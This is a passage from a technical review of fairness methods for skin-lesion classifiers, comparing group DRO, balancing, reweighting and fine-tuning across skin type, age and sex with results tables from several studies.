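Even if the training objective makes little difference, the choice among trained networks may still matter. Zong and colleagues trained ERM networks with many settings and compared three ways of choosing one. The first, which is the usual method, picks the network with the best overall validation score. The second discards any network if another is better on at least one group and no worse on the rest, then picks the remaining network with the highest worst-group AUC. The third picks the network closest to a hypothetical one that has the best AUC achieved for each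 group.

Across the 18 combinations, selecting models by worst-group performance gave a significantly better worst-group AUC than selecting them by overall performance, with average ranks of 1.5 and 2.5 out of three. The researchers found no significant loss in overall AUC, but the result was close, since the ranks differed by 0.73 places and the usual formula requires a difference of 0.78 for significance.

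This is an attractive finding, since it costs almost nothing and needs group labels only for the validation images. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that JTT worked poorly when they chose its settings by average accuracy. But the benefit hardly appears in the skin results:

| Worst-group AUC of ERM | Chosen by overall score | Chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | 91.4 | 90.7 |
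| HAM10000, by age | 76.8 | 77.5 |
| HAM10000, by sex | 84.1 | 83.1 |

In two of the three cases, choosing by the worst group gave a slightly lower worst-group score on the test images, probably because the validation sets are as small as the test sets. The method should work better with a larger validation set, which a developer could get by using several splits of the data.

### Diagnoses as groups

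Rare diseases can also be the worst-served groups. In *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) treated the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 as groups and compared ERM, balancing and their own method. Their method looks for the classifier with the smallest gap between groups, among those that cannot be improved for one group without harming another. It repeatedly trains the network, finds the group with the highest validation loss and increases the penalty on that group's loss. Because it uses validation losses, it is less likely than plain group DRO to neglect a small group that the network has memorised.

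The table gives the percentage of images with each diagnosis that the network labelled correctly.

| Diagnosis | Share of images | ERM | Balancing | Martinez and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mole | 81.0% | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| Benign keratosis | 7.2% | 36.7 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Melanoma | 4.8% | 32.7 | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2.7% | 56.7 | 76.7 | 56.7 |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 2.5% | 3.7 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
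| Vascular lesion | 1.3% | 0.0 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.5% | 0.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Mean over diagnoses | | 32.3 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| Mean over images | | 83.6 | 84.8 | 78.6 |

ERM performed very poorly on the rarest diagnoses. Balancing corrected most of this and slightly raised accuracy over all images. The new method matched balancing on mean accuracy across diagnoses. Its accuracy over all images was 6 points lower, but its accuracy on the worst diagnosis was 51.9%, compared with 33.3% for balancing.

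That advantage on the worst diagnosis depends on very few images. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of only six dermatofibromas, of which balancing classified two correctly and the new method four. Without dermatofibroma, the worst accuracy under balancing would be 48.1%, for melanoma, and the new method's lead would shrink to less than 4 percentage points.

The 2020 version of the work gives somewhat better evidence. Martinez and colleagues chose the classifier with the lowest worst-group loss and measured the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better). The score for the worst diagnosis was 1.38 under ERM, 0.64 under balancing and 0.56 under their minimax training. The average over images worsened in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.41 to 0.49. Minimax training improved on balancing for the worst diagnosis,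 but most of the improvement over ERM came from balancing.

It is unclear how much this applies to patient groups, which mostly share the same diagnoses. Martinez and colleagues used diagnoses as their groups because they found no significant disparity by age under ERM, whereas the MEDFAIR result for age shows a gap of nearly 15 points. The two findings need not conflict, because the tasks and measures differed, but they show how much an age gap can depend on how researchers measure it.

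### Does group DRO make uncertainty estimates worse?

A classifier can be safer if it reports high uncertainty when its prediction might be wrong, because a doctor can then examine those cases. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) tested whether balancing and group DRO affect how reliable these uncertainty estimates are. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish eight diagnoses in the ISIC 2019 images and divided patients into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over.

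To estimate uncertainty, they ran several networks many times with some units randomly switched off and measured the spread of the predicted probabilities. They then removed the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good for both age groups, accuracy should rise and the gap between the groups should shrink as more of the uncertain cases are removed.

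The network trained with ERM made more mistakes in one age group, but it tended to be more uncertain about those mistakes. Balancing gave a smaller gap between the groups at first, with lower accuracy in both. The gap grew as the researchers removed uncertain cases, because the balanced network made confident mistakes more often in one group than in the other.

Group DRO had slightly higher overall accuracy than ERM, and higher accuracy on common diagnoses such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, but it had a large accuracy gap between patient groups before uncertain cases were removed. Removing those cases narrowed the gap for some diagnoses but slightly widened it for overall accuracy and for rare diagnoses such as dermatofibroma. Mehta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped patients by sex.

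Group DRO seems to make uncertainty estimates somewhat less even across age groups, though it did less harm than balancing. The gaps in overall accuracy were only a few percentage points. The comparison is also unfair to balancing, because the researchers balanced the data by discarding images. That left 14,502 images for training, compared with 19,152 for ERM and group DRO. Losing nearly a quarter of the data could explain some of the drop in accuracy. Sampling the smaller group more often would have avoided discarding images.

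SWAD may have a related weakness. When Zong and colleagues grouped patients by sex in their benchmark, SWAD's risk estimates for chest X-rays from a new source differed from the true frequencies by 0.26 on average, compared with about 0.12 for ERM. Developers who use SWAD should probably recalibrate its scores.

### Skin tone without fixed groups

When skin tone is divided into a few types, the measured gap depends on where the divisions fall. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) treats skin tone as continuous and compares the gaps measured with three tone groups and with six, using HAM10000 and a second dermoscopic collection, BCN. Every measure of the gap was larger with six groups. On HAM10000, the gap in F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are positive, grew by 33 to 42 percentage points.

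The study attributes much of that increase to groups so small that a few mistakes greatly change the score. They could also cause group DRO to give too much weight to the wrong groups.

One alternative is to weight each training image according to how common its skin tone is. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) does this by comparing the distribution of skin colours in each image with those in the other images, using eleven distance measures. The weights depend on the density of similar skin tones, not on the network's loss, so the method is a continuous form of balancing rather than DRO.

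The results varied with the network. In a ResNet, reweighting reduced the correlation between skin tone and accuracy under seven of the eleven distance measures. Only some of the measures helped in MobileNet, a smaller network, and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. According to the study, reweighting can reduce a strong correlation but may make matters worse when the original correlation is weak. With eleven measures, some would look successful by chance, so a developer would need to choose one using separate data before relying on it.

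Balancing by skin type does not guarantee equal performance either. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) reports that networks trained on equal numbers of images from three skin-type groups still performed unequally across them. Training a separate network for each group raised the AUC in all three groups and narrowed the gap between them, which suggests that the single network did not adapt enough to each group.

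### Larger pretrained networks

Most of these comparisons used networks pretrained on about a million everyday photographs. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a much broader collection of images, sometimes paired with text. Such a model may already extract features that work for all groups, which would leave less for group DRO to correct.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FairMedFM*, tested group DRO with two ways of adapting these models. Linear probing trains only a new final layer on top of the pretrained network. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") also leaves the original parameters unchanged, but adds small sets of trainable parameters inside the network, so the features can change. The table gives AUCs multiplied by 100, averaged over a chest X-ray collection, an eye image collection and HAM10000.

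| Training | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 75.5 | 76.0 | 0.5 |
| Linear probing with balancing | 76.0 | 75.5 | 0.6 |
| Linear probing with group DRO | 75.2 | 75.7 | 0.5 |
| LoRA | 83.3 | 81.3 | 2.0 |
| LoRA with balancing | 84.3 | 82.5 | 1.9 |
| LoRA with group DRO | 80.0 | 78.7 | 1.2 |

With linear probing, the AUC gap between women and men was so small that neither method had much to improve. With LoRA, group DRO narrowed the gap by 0.7 points, but it did so by levelling down, lowering the AUC by 3.3 points for women and 2.6 for men. Balancing raised the AUC for both sexes by about a point.

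The averages do not show the results for skin images alone, and sex is not the attribute of most concern in dermatology. Jin and colleagues suggest that methods developed for small networks may not suit much larger ones. Tuning is another possible explanation, since group DRO needs the right amount of regularisation, and the best setting for a ResNet may be wrong for LoRA.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to skin type. Its benchmark tests ResNet-18 and three foundation models (CLIP, MedCLIP and DINOv2) on HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. Its measures include the gap and the worst-group AUC. One of its methods, FIS, reweights group losses to equalise performance, which is closer to minimising the gap than to maximising the worst-group score.

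Better pretraining may also reduce the gap without any special objective. *DermINO* (2025), which presents a foundation model for dermatology, reports stable performance across all six skin types on a version of Fitzpatrick17k. It also reports that two rival models performed relatively well on types III and IV despite having no Asian or darker-skinned patients in their training data, and attributes this to both varied images and pretraining design. If these results hold for cancer on the darkest skin, group DRO would have little left to improve, but Fitzpatrick17k has too few such images to tell.

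## Tests on skin collections the model has not seen

Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) has 48 cancers on skin types V–VI, compared with about 20 in a random tenth of Fitzpatrick17k. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three existing classifiers on DDI, then retrained one of them with group DRO.

### Three existing classifiers on DDI

The developers of ModelDerm, an online service, trained it mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. The researchers themselves trained the other two networks, which share a design. They trained DeepDerm on five sources of clinical and dermoscopic images, and the third network only on HAM10000.

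The study's preprint, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), used 440 images. Daneshjou and colleagues then extended their search of Black patients' hospital records to include those of Hispanic and Latino patients. The version published in 2022 used 656 images. All 216 additional images show skin types III–IV, so the AUCs for types I–II and V–VI are the same in both versions.

| Classifier | Own test data | DDI, 440 images | DDI, 656 images | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI |
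|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Even on types I–II, the AUCs are 0.20 to 0.30 lower than on the classifiers' own test data, a larger drop than the gap between light and dark skin. One likely reason is that doctors had found every benign lesion in DDI suspicious enough to biopsy. The HAM10000 network was also trained on dermoscopic images but tested here on ordinary photographs.

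At the thresholds from the classifiers' original data, DeepDerm's sensitivity was 0.69 on light skin (types I–II) and 0.23 on dark skin (types V–VI). But it flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin, so on dark skin it flagged benign lesions more often than cancers. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch more cancers, but because its AUC there was 0.50, it would flag benign lesions at about the same rate. The HAM10000 network had the best AUC of the three but classified nearly every lesion as benign, and its sensitivity fell from 0.68 on its own test data to 0.06 on DDI. A better threshold could help that network considerably.

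Three dermatologists who saw only the photographs showed a similar gap in performance. Their combined votes gave an AUC of 0.75 on types I–II and 0.62 on types V–VI. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the photographs or the diseases, and two-thirds of the cancers on types V–VI are uncommon, compared with a seventh on types I–II.

Rulers and pen marks do not seem to explain why DeepDerm did worse on images of dark skin. The model did somewhat worse on images with such marks, but the images of dark skin had fewer of them.

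### Retraining DeepDerm with group DRO

DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers used the source of each image as a stand-in, assuming that the mix of skin colours differed between sources. The five sources were ISIC, two Stanford collections, the Dermofit library from Edinburgh and images from the web. The researchers split each source into benign and malignant images, giving ten groups.

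They also tried two methods meant to make the network's internal features similar across groups. CORAL adds a penalty when the features' averages, or the way they vary together, differ between groups. CDANN trains a second network to predict the group from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that make this prediction harder. The researchers trained each method five times and averaged the AUCs.

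| Training | 440 images: all | Types I–II | Types V–VI | 656 images: all | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| CDANN | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Group DRO did not improve the AUC on dark skin but slightly raised it on light skin, so the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.12 in the preprint and to 0.13 in the later version. Both feature-alignment methods lowered the AUC on dark skin.

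The overall AUC nevertheless rose by 0.04 with group DRO, more than it rose within either skin-type group. Most of the rise came from pairs of lesions on different skin types. The AUC for these pairs, estimated from the preprint's figures, went from about 0.50 to about 0.58. Group DRO may have made scores on light and dark skin more comparable, which could narrow the difference in sensitivity at a shared threshold. This is a guess, because the study gives only AUCs for the retrained networks.

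The result on dark skin is also imprecise. With 48 cancers and 159 benign lesions, the 95% interval for ERM runs from 0.41 to 0.58. The interval for group DRO is much narrower, from 0.48 to 0.53, but it reflects only the variation between five training runs on the same test images. A real improvement of a few hundredths could easily have gone undetected.

The comparison with ERM has other weaknesses. ERM training balanced only the two diagnoses, whereas group DRO training balanced all ten groups, and no run balanced the ten groups without group DRO. The researchers also added a regularisation penalty to group DRO but do not report its strength, although the strength of the penalty made a large difference in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

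### Wrong groups or too few images?

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* attributes the null result to a lack of diverse training data, not to the methods. The experiment cannot support ruling out the methods, because none of the groups used in group DRO isolated dark skin.

Suppose the groups are image sources, and dark skin makes up between 1% and 8% of the images in each. Even if group DRO put all its weight on the source with the most dark skin, 92% of that weight would go to images of lighter skin. Within a source, group DRO minimises the average loss just as ERM does, so a small minority has as little influence as it would if ERM were trained on that source. Group DRO might not even give that source the most weight, because it favours sources with high loss, and the highest loss could come from blurred web photographs or unreliable labels.

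A lack of data is also a plausible explanation. The researchers describe DeepDerm's training patients as predominantly white, and without skin-type labels nobody knows how many images show types V–VI. If almost none do, training with the correct groups would not have helped much either. DDI also contains uncommon diseases and a high share of ambiguous lesions, so it is not a mixture of the ten training groups, and group DRO's guarantee does not apply to it.

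The null result is therefore weak evidence against group DRO with skin types as groups, but better evidence against using image source as a substitute for skin type. A useful follow-up would be to label the training images by skin type, then compare ERM, balancing and group DRO on the same data. Bissoto and colleagues' external tests did not make this comparison, since their groups were combinations of artefacts and diagnosis.

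### Fine-tuning on diverse images

Daneshjou and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network, meaning they continued training both networks on new images from DDI. They could not do this with ModelDerm because they had access only to its online service.

They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing, with the same mix of skin types and diagnoses in each part. They repeated this with 20 random splits. During training they blended pairs of images and their labels, a common way to reduce overfitting. The AUCs below come from the March 2022 manuscript.

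| Network | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Performance on dark skin improved by 0.20 or more, and performance on light skin did not fall. Both networks also did better on types V–VI than the three dermatologists did. Daneshjou and colleagues likewise report in their published abstract that fine-tuning closed the performance gap.

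This was still ERM, which minimises the average loss, but on a well-chosen collection it did what group DRO on the original collection had failed to do. DDI has almost equal numbers of images of skin types I–II and V–VI, so averaging the loss over its images gives the two ends of the scale almost equal weight.

But the comparison is uneven. The fine-tuned networks were tested on images from the same collection used for fine-tuning, while group DRO was tested on a collection not used in its training. Fine-tuning could have adapted the networks to Stanford's cameras and DDI's mix of diseases as well as to dark skin. DeepDerm's gain of 0.11 on types I–II suggests that some of this broader adaptation occurred. Isolating the effect of skin tone would require comparing these networks with others fine-tuned on the same number of DDI images of light skin only.

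The samples are also small, with about 29 cancers on skin types V–VI in each training part and about ten in each test part. Averaging over 20 splits reduces some of the chance variation, but every split draws on the same 48 cancers. The preprint's 440 images came from 390 patients, and the manuscript does not mention keeping all of a patient's images in the same part, so the scores may be slightly too high.

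*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* presents the study as support for deliberate dataset design, but adds that demographic balance alone does not remove bias. This caveat seems right, since DDI also added biopsy-based labels and rare diseases. The experiment does not show whether group DRO would have improved the fine-tuning further, because the researchers applied the robust methods only to DeepDerm's original training images.

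The network that Groh and colleagues used to advise doctors also reached similar accuracy across skin types after fine-tuning on diverse images without a worst-group objective. But its accuracy over nine classes was only 47%, and the 364 test images mostly showed inflammatory diseases, so the result is little evidence about skin cancer.

### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

A developer usually chooses a network by its performance on data from the hospital where it was trained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* whether a network that is fair at that hospital will also be fair elsewhere. They compared ERM, balancing, group DRO, two methods meant to remove information about the patient's group from the network's features (DANN and CDANN), and averaging the network's parameters during training.

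The skin part of the study used 32,259 images from the ISIC 2020 collection, with age and sex as the attributes. The networks were trained to recognise images with no disease, and the researchers measured how often they wrongly cleared a patient who had a disease. The gaps between groups in this error rate were below 2 percentage points, so group DRO had very little to correct. Most networks, including those trained by ERM, combined good accuracy with a small gap. The study did not examine skin type, and it tested the skin networks only on held-out images from the same collection.

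The evidence about new hospitals comes entirely from chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues trained networks on one American collection and tested them on five others. Networks with a high AUC at the training hospital tended to have one elsewhere too, but their fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap at the training hospital and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

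The researchers explain this by splitting the gap into parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the training hospital + rise in group 1's error − rise in group 2's error

In one of their examples, a network had almost no gap between women and men at the hospital where it was trained. At another hospital, the rate at which it wrongly cleared sick patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. Group DRO targets the first term, the error at the training hospital. Its guarantee covers the other two terms only if the new patients are a mixture of its training groups. For DeepDerm, nobody can calculate the first term, because its training images have no skin-type labels.

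Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network when only data from the training hospital are available. They first excluded any network whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM network. Choosing the network whose features least predicted the patient's group gave a smaller gap on data from elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the training hospital. To apply this rule, a developer freezes each network, trains a simple classifier to predict the group from its features and picks the network whose classifier does worst.

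DANN had the smallest average gap of the training methods at the new hospitals, ahead of ERM and group DRO. Yang and colleagues report *p*-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, which covered 42 combinations of hospital, disease and attribute. A rank test on 42 values per method cannot produce a *p*-value anywhere near that small, so they presumably treated their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent data. The ordering may be correct, but it is far less certain than the *p*-values imply.

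The rule may not work as well for skin. Skin images reveal a patient's sex and age less clearly than X-rays do, so the candidate networks may differ less in how much of this information they encode. In the DDI study, CDANN, a method closely related to DANN, lowered the AUC on dark skin, although it was hiding the image source rather than the skin type. Hiding skin type might also remove information the network needs if the same appearance carries different risks on different skin types.

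In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, co-author Haoran Zhang recommends that hospitals test outside models on their own patients, and train models on their own data when they have enough. Yang and colleagues note that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external tests of clinical AI.

### External tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test more often on photographs of dark skin and on smartphone images, where Tjiu and Lu found that performance drops. Some of these tests evaluate finished products. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested diagnostic apps on 102 DDI images. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, cites a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, which found significantly lower accuracy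 for melanoma on skin types III–VI than on lighter skin. Although tests of finished products can detect such a gap, they can't be used to compare training objectives.

Three studies from 2026 compare training methods: *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu), *MIFR* (Njih, Guifo Fodjo and colleagues) and *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee). They compare other methods with ERM, in some cases with balancing or weighting by diagnosis, but none includes group DRO or another robust objective.

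| Study | Training data | External skin test | Group DRO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshjou and colleagues | Five mixed sources | DDI | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | ISIC 2020 | None | Yes |
| Mexia Diaz and colleagues | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20, SCIN | No |
| Njih and colleagues | HIBA, Derm7pt | PAD-UFES-20, ISIC 2019 | No |
| Attia and Mukherjee | HAM10000 | 100 ISIC images of dark skin | No |

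Mexia Diaz and colleagues tested three methods that try to remove the influence of skin type. To measure fairness for cancer, they divided the lowest sensitivity of any skin type by the highest, separately for malignant and benign lesions, and averaged the two ratios. A score of 1 means equal sensitivity across skin types. On held-out Fitzpatrick17k images, the FairDisCo method scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.77. On PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs, FairDisCo scored 0.39 and the baseline 0.42.

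The reversal fits the X-ray finding that fairness often fails to carry over to new datasets, but both differences are within the variation between runs. The best combination on PAD-UFES-20 scored 0.56. It paired TABE, which trains the model to keep skin type out of its features, with a foundation model pretrained on skin images.

PAD-UFES-20 has too few images of dark skin to measure performance on it reliably. In the version used in this study, nine of the 1,212 images show types V–VI, and only two of those show type VI, one malignant and one benign. If the researchers scored the six types separately, misclassifying that benign image would set the benign ratio to zero and cap the average at 0.5, however well the network classified the other images.

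The same study trained networks to tell eczema from psoriasis and tested them on SCIN, a set of photographs that patients took themselves. SCIN has more images of dark skin, including 104 of types V–VI. FairDisCo with the foundation model came closest to equal accuracy across skin types, with a ratio of 0.92, but its overall accuracy fell. Random guessing would also give a ratio close to 1, so this may be a case of levelling down.

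Njih and colleagues trained on pairs of clinical and dermoscopic photographs of the same lesion. Their method, MIFR, trains the model to extract similar features from both photographs while hiding skin type from those features. They compared it with FairDisCo and with PatchAlign, which matches parts of an image to written descriptions of the disease. The gap below is the difference in accuracy between skin types. The ratio uses accuracy within each diagnosis, so rare diagnoses affect it more.

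| Method | Accuracy, PAD-UFES-20 | Gap, PAD-UFES-20 | Ratio, PAD-UFES-20 | Ratio, same-dataset test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM weighted by diagnosis | 75.3% | 20.7 points | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| FairDisCo | 78.4% | 14.8 points | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| PatchAlign | 75.0% | 7.6 points | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| MIFR | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 0.54 | 0.87 |

MIFR had the best ratio of the four methods in the same-dataset test and the worst on PAD-UFES-20, although its accuracy gap there was smaller than ERM's. Njih and colleagues suspect that the change in disease mix is responsible, since 74% of the external images show basal cell carcinoma. Only 52 show melanoma, which leaves very few images per skin type for calculating the ratio. On ISIC 2019, MIFR's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.87 for weighted ERM, so its advantage on smartphone photographs did not extend to dermoscopic ones.

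Attia and Mukherjee's test set contains much more dark skin. It has 50 melanomas and 50 other lesions, all from ISIC, and excludes any image that is also in HAM10000. Their method uses the network's own attention maps to locate the lesion, keeping only maps that remain stable when the image changes slightly. It then replaces the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of various tones and trains the network on the altered images.

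The method reportedly kept accuracy about the same and cut errors caused by the background almost fourfold. A control with random backgrounds indicated that the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis rather than from using realistic skin tones. The method therefore reduces reliance on shortcuts, as group DRO is meant to do with planted artefacts, but it needs no skin-type labels.

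Fifty melanomas give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points if the true value were 80%. Attia and Mukherjee also separate images that resemble the training data from those that do not, to avoid penalising the network for unfamiliar input. This separation helps explain errors, but a clinic must also diagnose patients whose images do not resemble the training data, so comparisons between training methods should use all 100 images.

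## Studies of what causes the gap and whether the chosen groups capture it

Group DRO gives more weight to a group whose loss is high. If the images a network gets wrong have something else in common, such as a rare disease or a particular camera, they will be spread across the groups, and reweighting the groups cannot single them out. A gap between skin types therefore justifies using skin types as groups only if skin type separates the images the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Researchers who looked for what separates them often found that it was disease rather than skin type.

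### An age gap that appeared only at new clinics

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained networks on 12,024 American teledermatology cases to recognise 26 common skin conditions, with a 27th category for everything else. They then tested the networks on teledermatology cases from Colombia and on cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among a network's top three.

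| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The gap between age bands was 1 point in the United States, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. Group DRO with age bands as groups would probably have changed little, because the American cases had almost no gap for it to reduce.

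To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a causal diagram in which age and sex influence which disease a patient has, and all three influence how the photograph looks. The clinic may have an arrow to any of these four variables. An arrow from clinic to disease means that patients of the same age and sex get different diagnoses at the two clinics, either because they have different diseases or because doctors label them differently.

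They tested each arrow separately. For age and sex, they compared the patients directly. For disease, they first weighted the patients so that both places had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each diagnosis was. For the photographs, they also weighted by diagnosis, then compared the outputs of a network trained on the American cases.

The tests found differences along all three arrows in the diagram. Colombian patients were older than US patients, three of the 27 diagnoses differed in frequency after weighting, and the photographs differed too. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia. In the comparison with Australia and New Zealand, 25 diagnoses differed in frequency. Schrouff and colleagues call this combination of differences a compound shift. They warn that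 the tests can miss real differences when samples are small, and that the diagram is a simplification.

A compound shift is a serious problem for group DRO, whose guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups. Covering disease frequency as well as age and sex would take 216 groups (four age bands, two sexes and 27 diagnoses), with an average of 56 training cases each. Even then, the guarantee would not cover the change in the photographs.

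The age gap also differed by disease. In Australia and New Zealand, accuracy rose with age for seborrhoeic keratosis and fell with age for moles, so a single weight for older patients cannot suit both. Adding Australian and New Zealand cases roughly doubled the training set but barely changed the age gap in Colombia for the single top diagnosis, which went from 11.5 to 11.4 points.

Schrouff and colleagues corrected an age gap in a different model, which predicted long stays in intensive care, though they did not test group DRO. The correction cut the gap from 7 points to under 1 in the units that supplied the training data, but the gap grew from 7 points to 11 in other units.

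### Too few images or harder images?

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* examines age and sex by changing the training data. The researchers selected ISIC images to build training sets that differed in their mix of patients but always had equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. They tested every network on balanced sets.

The gap between the sexes mostly followed the share of men and women in the training images. Ordinary networks did better on men when most training images came from men, and about equally well on both sexes when the images were evenly split or mostly from women. Balancing the sexes in training should be enough to correct a gap of this kind.

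For age, by contrast, patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUC and the oldest patients generally the lowest, whether the training set was skewed towards younger patients, older patients or neither. The networks did best on the younger group even when trained on only about 117 images from people aged 50 or under and about 820 from people over 80, so a shortage of images cannot explain that result. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions harder to see on older skin.

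More images of older skin could still help, because the experiment mostly removed younger patients rather than adding older ones. The set favouring older patients was little more than half the size of the balanced one, and both had about 820 images from people over 80. With age bands as groups, group DRO would probably give the oldest band most of the weight, which helps only if the network can still learn more from those 820 images.

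### Disease mix or skin tone?

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, took a network trained on 41,290 cases and tested it at 22 clinics around San Francisco. The network's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients, compared with 83% of held-out cases from its development data. Age, sex and skin type were not significantly associated with the network's errors, but several categories of disease were. Skin infections, for example, were more common at the clinics than in the development data.

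When the researchers resampled the clinics' cases to match the disease mix of the development data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%, which suggests that disease mix explains most of the drop. The reverse comparison suggests a smaller role, because giving the development cases the clinics' disease mix lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%, less than half the original drop. Differences in the photographs, case difficulty, or the diseases within each broad category could account for the rest.

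The finding on skin type is weak for the darkest skin (types V–VI), because only 63 cases were in this group. Accuracy measured on so few cases is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so a large gap could have gone unnoticed.

Rikhye and colleagues also compared ways of adapting the network. Adjusting its scores to the clinics' disease mix, without retraining, raised accuracy by 4 points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients'. Retraining with extra cases from the clinics, mostly of diseases rare in the development data, raised it by about 11 points on both. Extra cases chosen at random raised it by only 2 and 7 points respectively, so choosing by disease improved accuracy, but it did not change how the network performed across demographic groups.

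In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (September 2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues used public data to try to separate the two explanations. They froze four networks and trained a simple classifier on each one's features. One network was trained on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, two were dermatology foundation models (DermLIP and MONET), and the fourth, DINOv3, was trained on general images.

The effect of skin tone was measured on DDI as the difference in balanced accuracy between the best- and worst-served skin types in telling malignant from benign lesions. The effect of disease was measured by comparing balanced accuracy on eight diagnoses in the cancer collections with that on seven broad disease categories in SCIN, where most images show conditions other than growths.

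| Network | Cancer collections | SCIN | Drop | Skin-tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone for all four networks. The table clearly supports this only for the cancer-trained network, and for DINOv3 the skin-tone gap is larger than the drop linked to disease mix. The tasks are also scored on different scales, because guessing scores 0.5 on the DDI task but about 0.13 on the others. As a share of the range between guessing and a perfect score, the cancer-trained network's drop is 0.49 and its skin-tone gap is 0.28, while DermLIP and DINOv3 lose more to skin tone than to disease.

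The skin-tone gaps are very uncertain as well. Each skin-type group had only 55 to 77 test images, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.12 between three groups even if a network performed equally well on all of them. The cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. SCIN also differs from the cancer collections in image type as well as disease, since it contains photographs that patients took themselves, while the cancer collections contain dermoscopic images.

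A second test gives better evidence that the cancer-trained network lacks useful features for other diseases. It measured the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours, judged by the network's features, that had the same label as the image. For the cancer-trained network, this share was 0.42 above chance on the cancer collections but only 0.06 above chance on SCIN, where DermLIP's was 0.23 above chance. Reweighting the cancer collections could not fix this directly, because diseases with no training images contribute nothing to the loss.

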